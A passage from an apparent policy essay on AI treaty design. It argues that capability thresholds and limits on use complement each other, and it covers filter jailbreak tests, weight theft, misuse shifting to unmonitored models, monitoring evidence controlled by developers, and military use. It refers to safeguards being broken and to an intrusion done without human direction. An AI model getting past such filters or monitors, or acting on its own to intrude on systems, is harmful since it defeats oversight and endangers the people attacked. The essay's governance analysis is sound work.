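Filters can also fail. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected system. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but in a public challenge several people did so within five days. A company can repair a filter after such a failure, but it cannot undo the theft of its weights. Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, a thief who copied the public product's weights would also get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. The weights therefore need security that suits the more dangerous version.

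A treaty could make tiered access compulsory for models above an agreed cyber threshold, but governments would have to decide who vets applicants. Testing whether applicants are responsible for the computers they want to check would be fairer than testing their nationality, as the American order of June 2026 did. Applicants should also be able to appeal to someone other than the company or its government.

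### How the halves support each other

Duties triggered by capability can begin before anyone misuses a model, and they do not depend on proving what a user intended. A developer required to isolate its models and monitor its tests can be at fault even when no person directed the harmful act, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Limits on use help when the capability threshold is wrong, because using a model that fell just below it to hack a hospital is still a crime.

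This second benefit depends on the treaty's wording. Suppose a threshold covers eight out of ten dangerous models, and monitoring detects half the forbidden uses of those eight. If misuse is spread evenly across the ten, monitoring detects 40% of it. But criminals would probably move to the two unmonitored models, and if half of all misuse took place there, monitoring would detect only 25%. A treaty that banned AI-assisted break-ins only with models above the threshold would leave break-ins with other models legal under its terms. It would be better to ban break-ins with any tool, and to use the threshold only to decide which developers must take precautions.

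### Where both halves fail

Capability triggers and limits on use can also fail for the same reason, because much of the evidence for both comes from the developer. A company that tests its models carelessly may miss a dangerous ability, and is probably also careless about monitoring how people use them. The regulator would then see a model that appears to be below the threshold and logs without violations. Independent tests reduce this problem, but Schwab and colleagues report that outside evaluators get inconsistent access and usually have only days to work.

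Combining capability triggers with limits on use works for open-weight models only until their release. The EU can require a developer to assess such a model if it poses systemic risk, and the Commission can order its withdrawal after release, but withdrawal does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A small model fine-tuned for attacks may avoid both controls from the start, because its training stays below the threshold and its owner runs it privately.

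States' own activities are the hardest case. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The If Anyone Builds It draft does apply to armed forces, but it is meant to prevent superintelligence, not cyberattacks. If the military unit already had the flaw-finding model when that treaty took effect, it could run a copy on a dozen unmonitored chips and use it to attack a foreign hospital without breaching the treaty's limits on training or chips. The government of the hospital's country would have to rely on other international law, and would first have to find out who was responsible.
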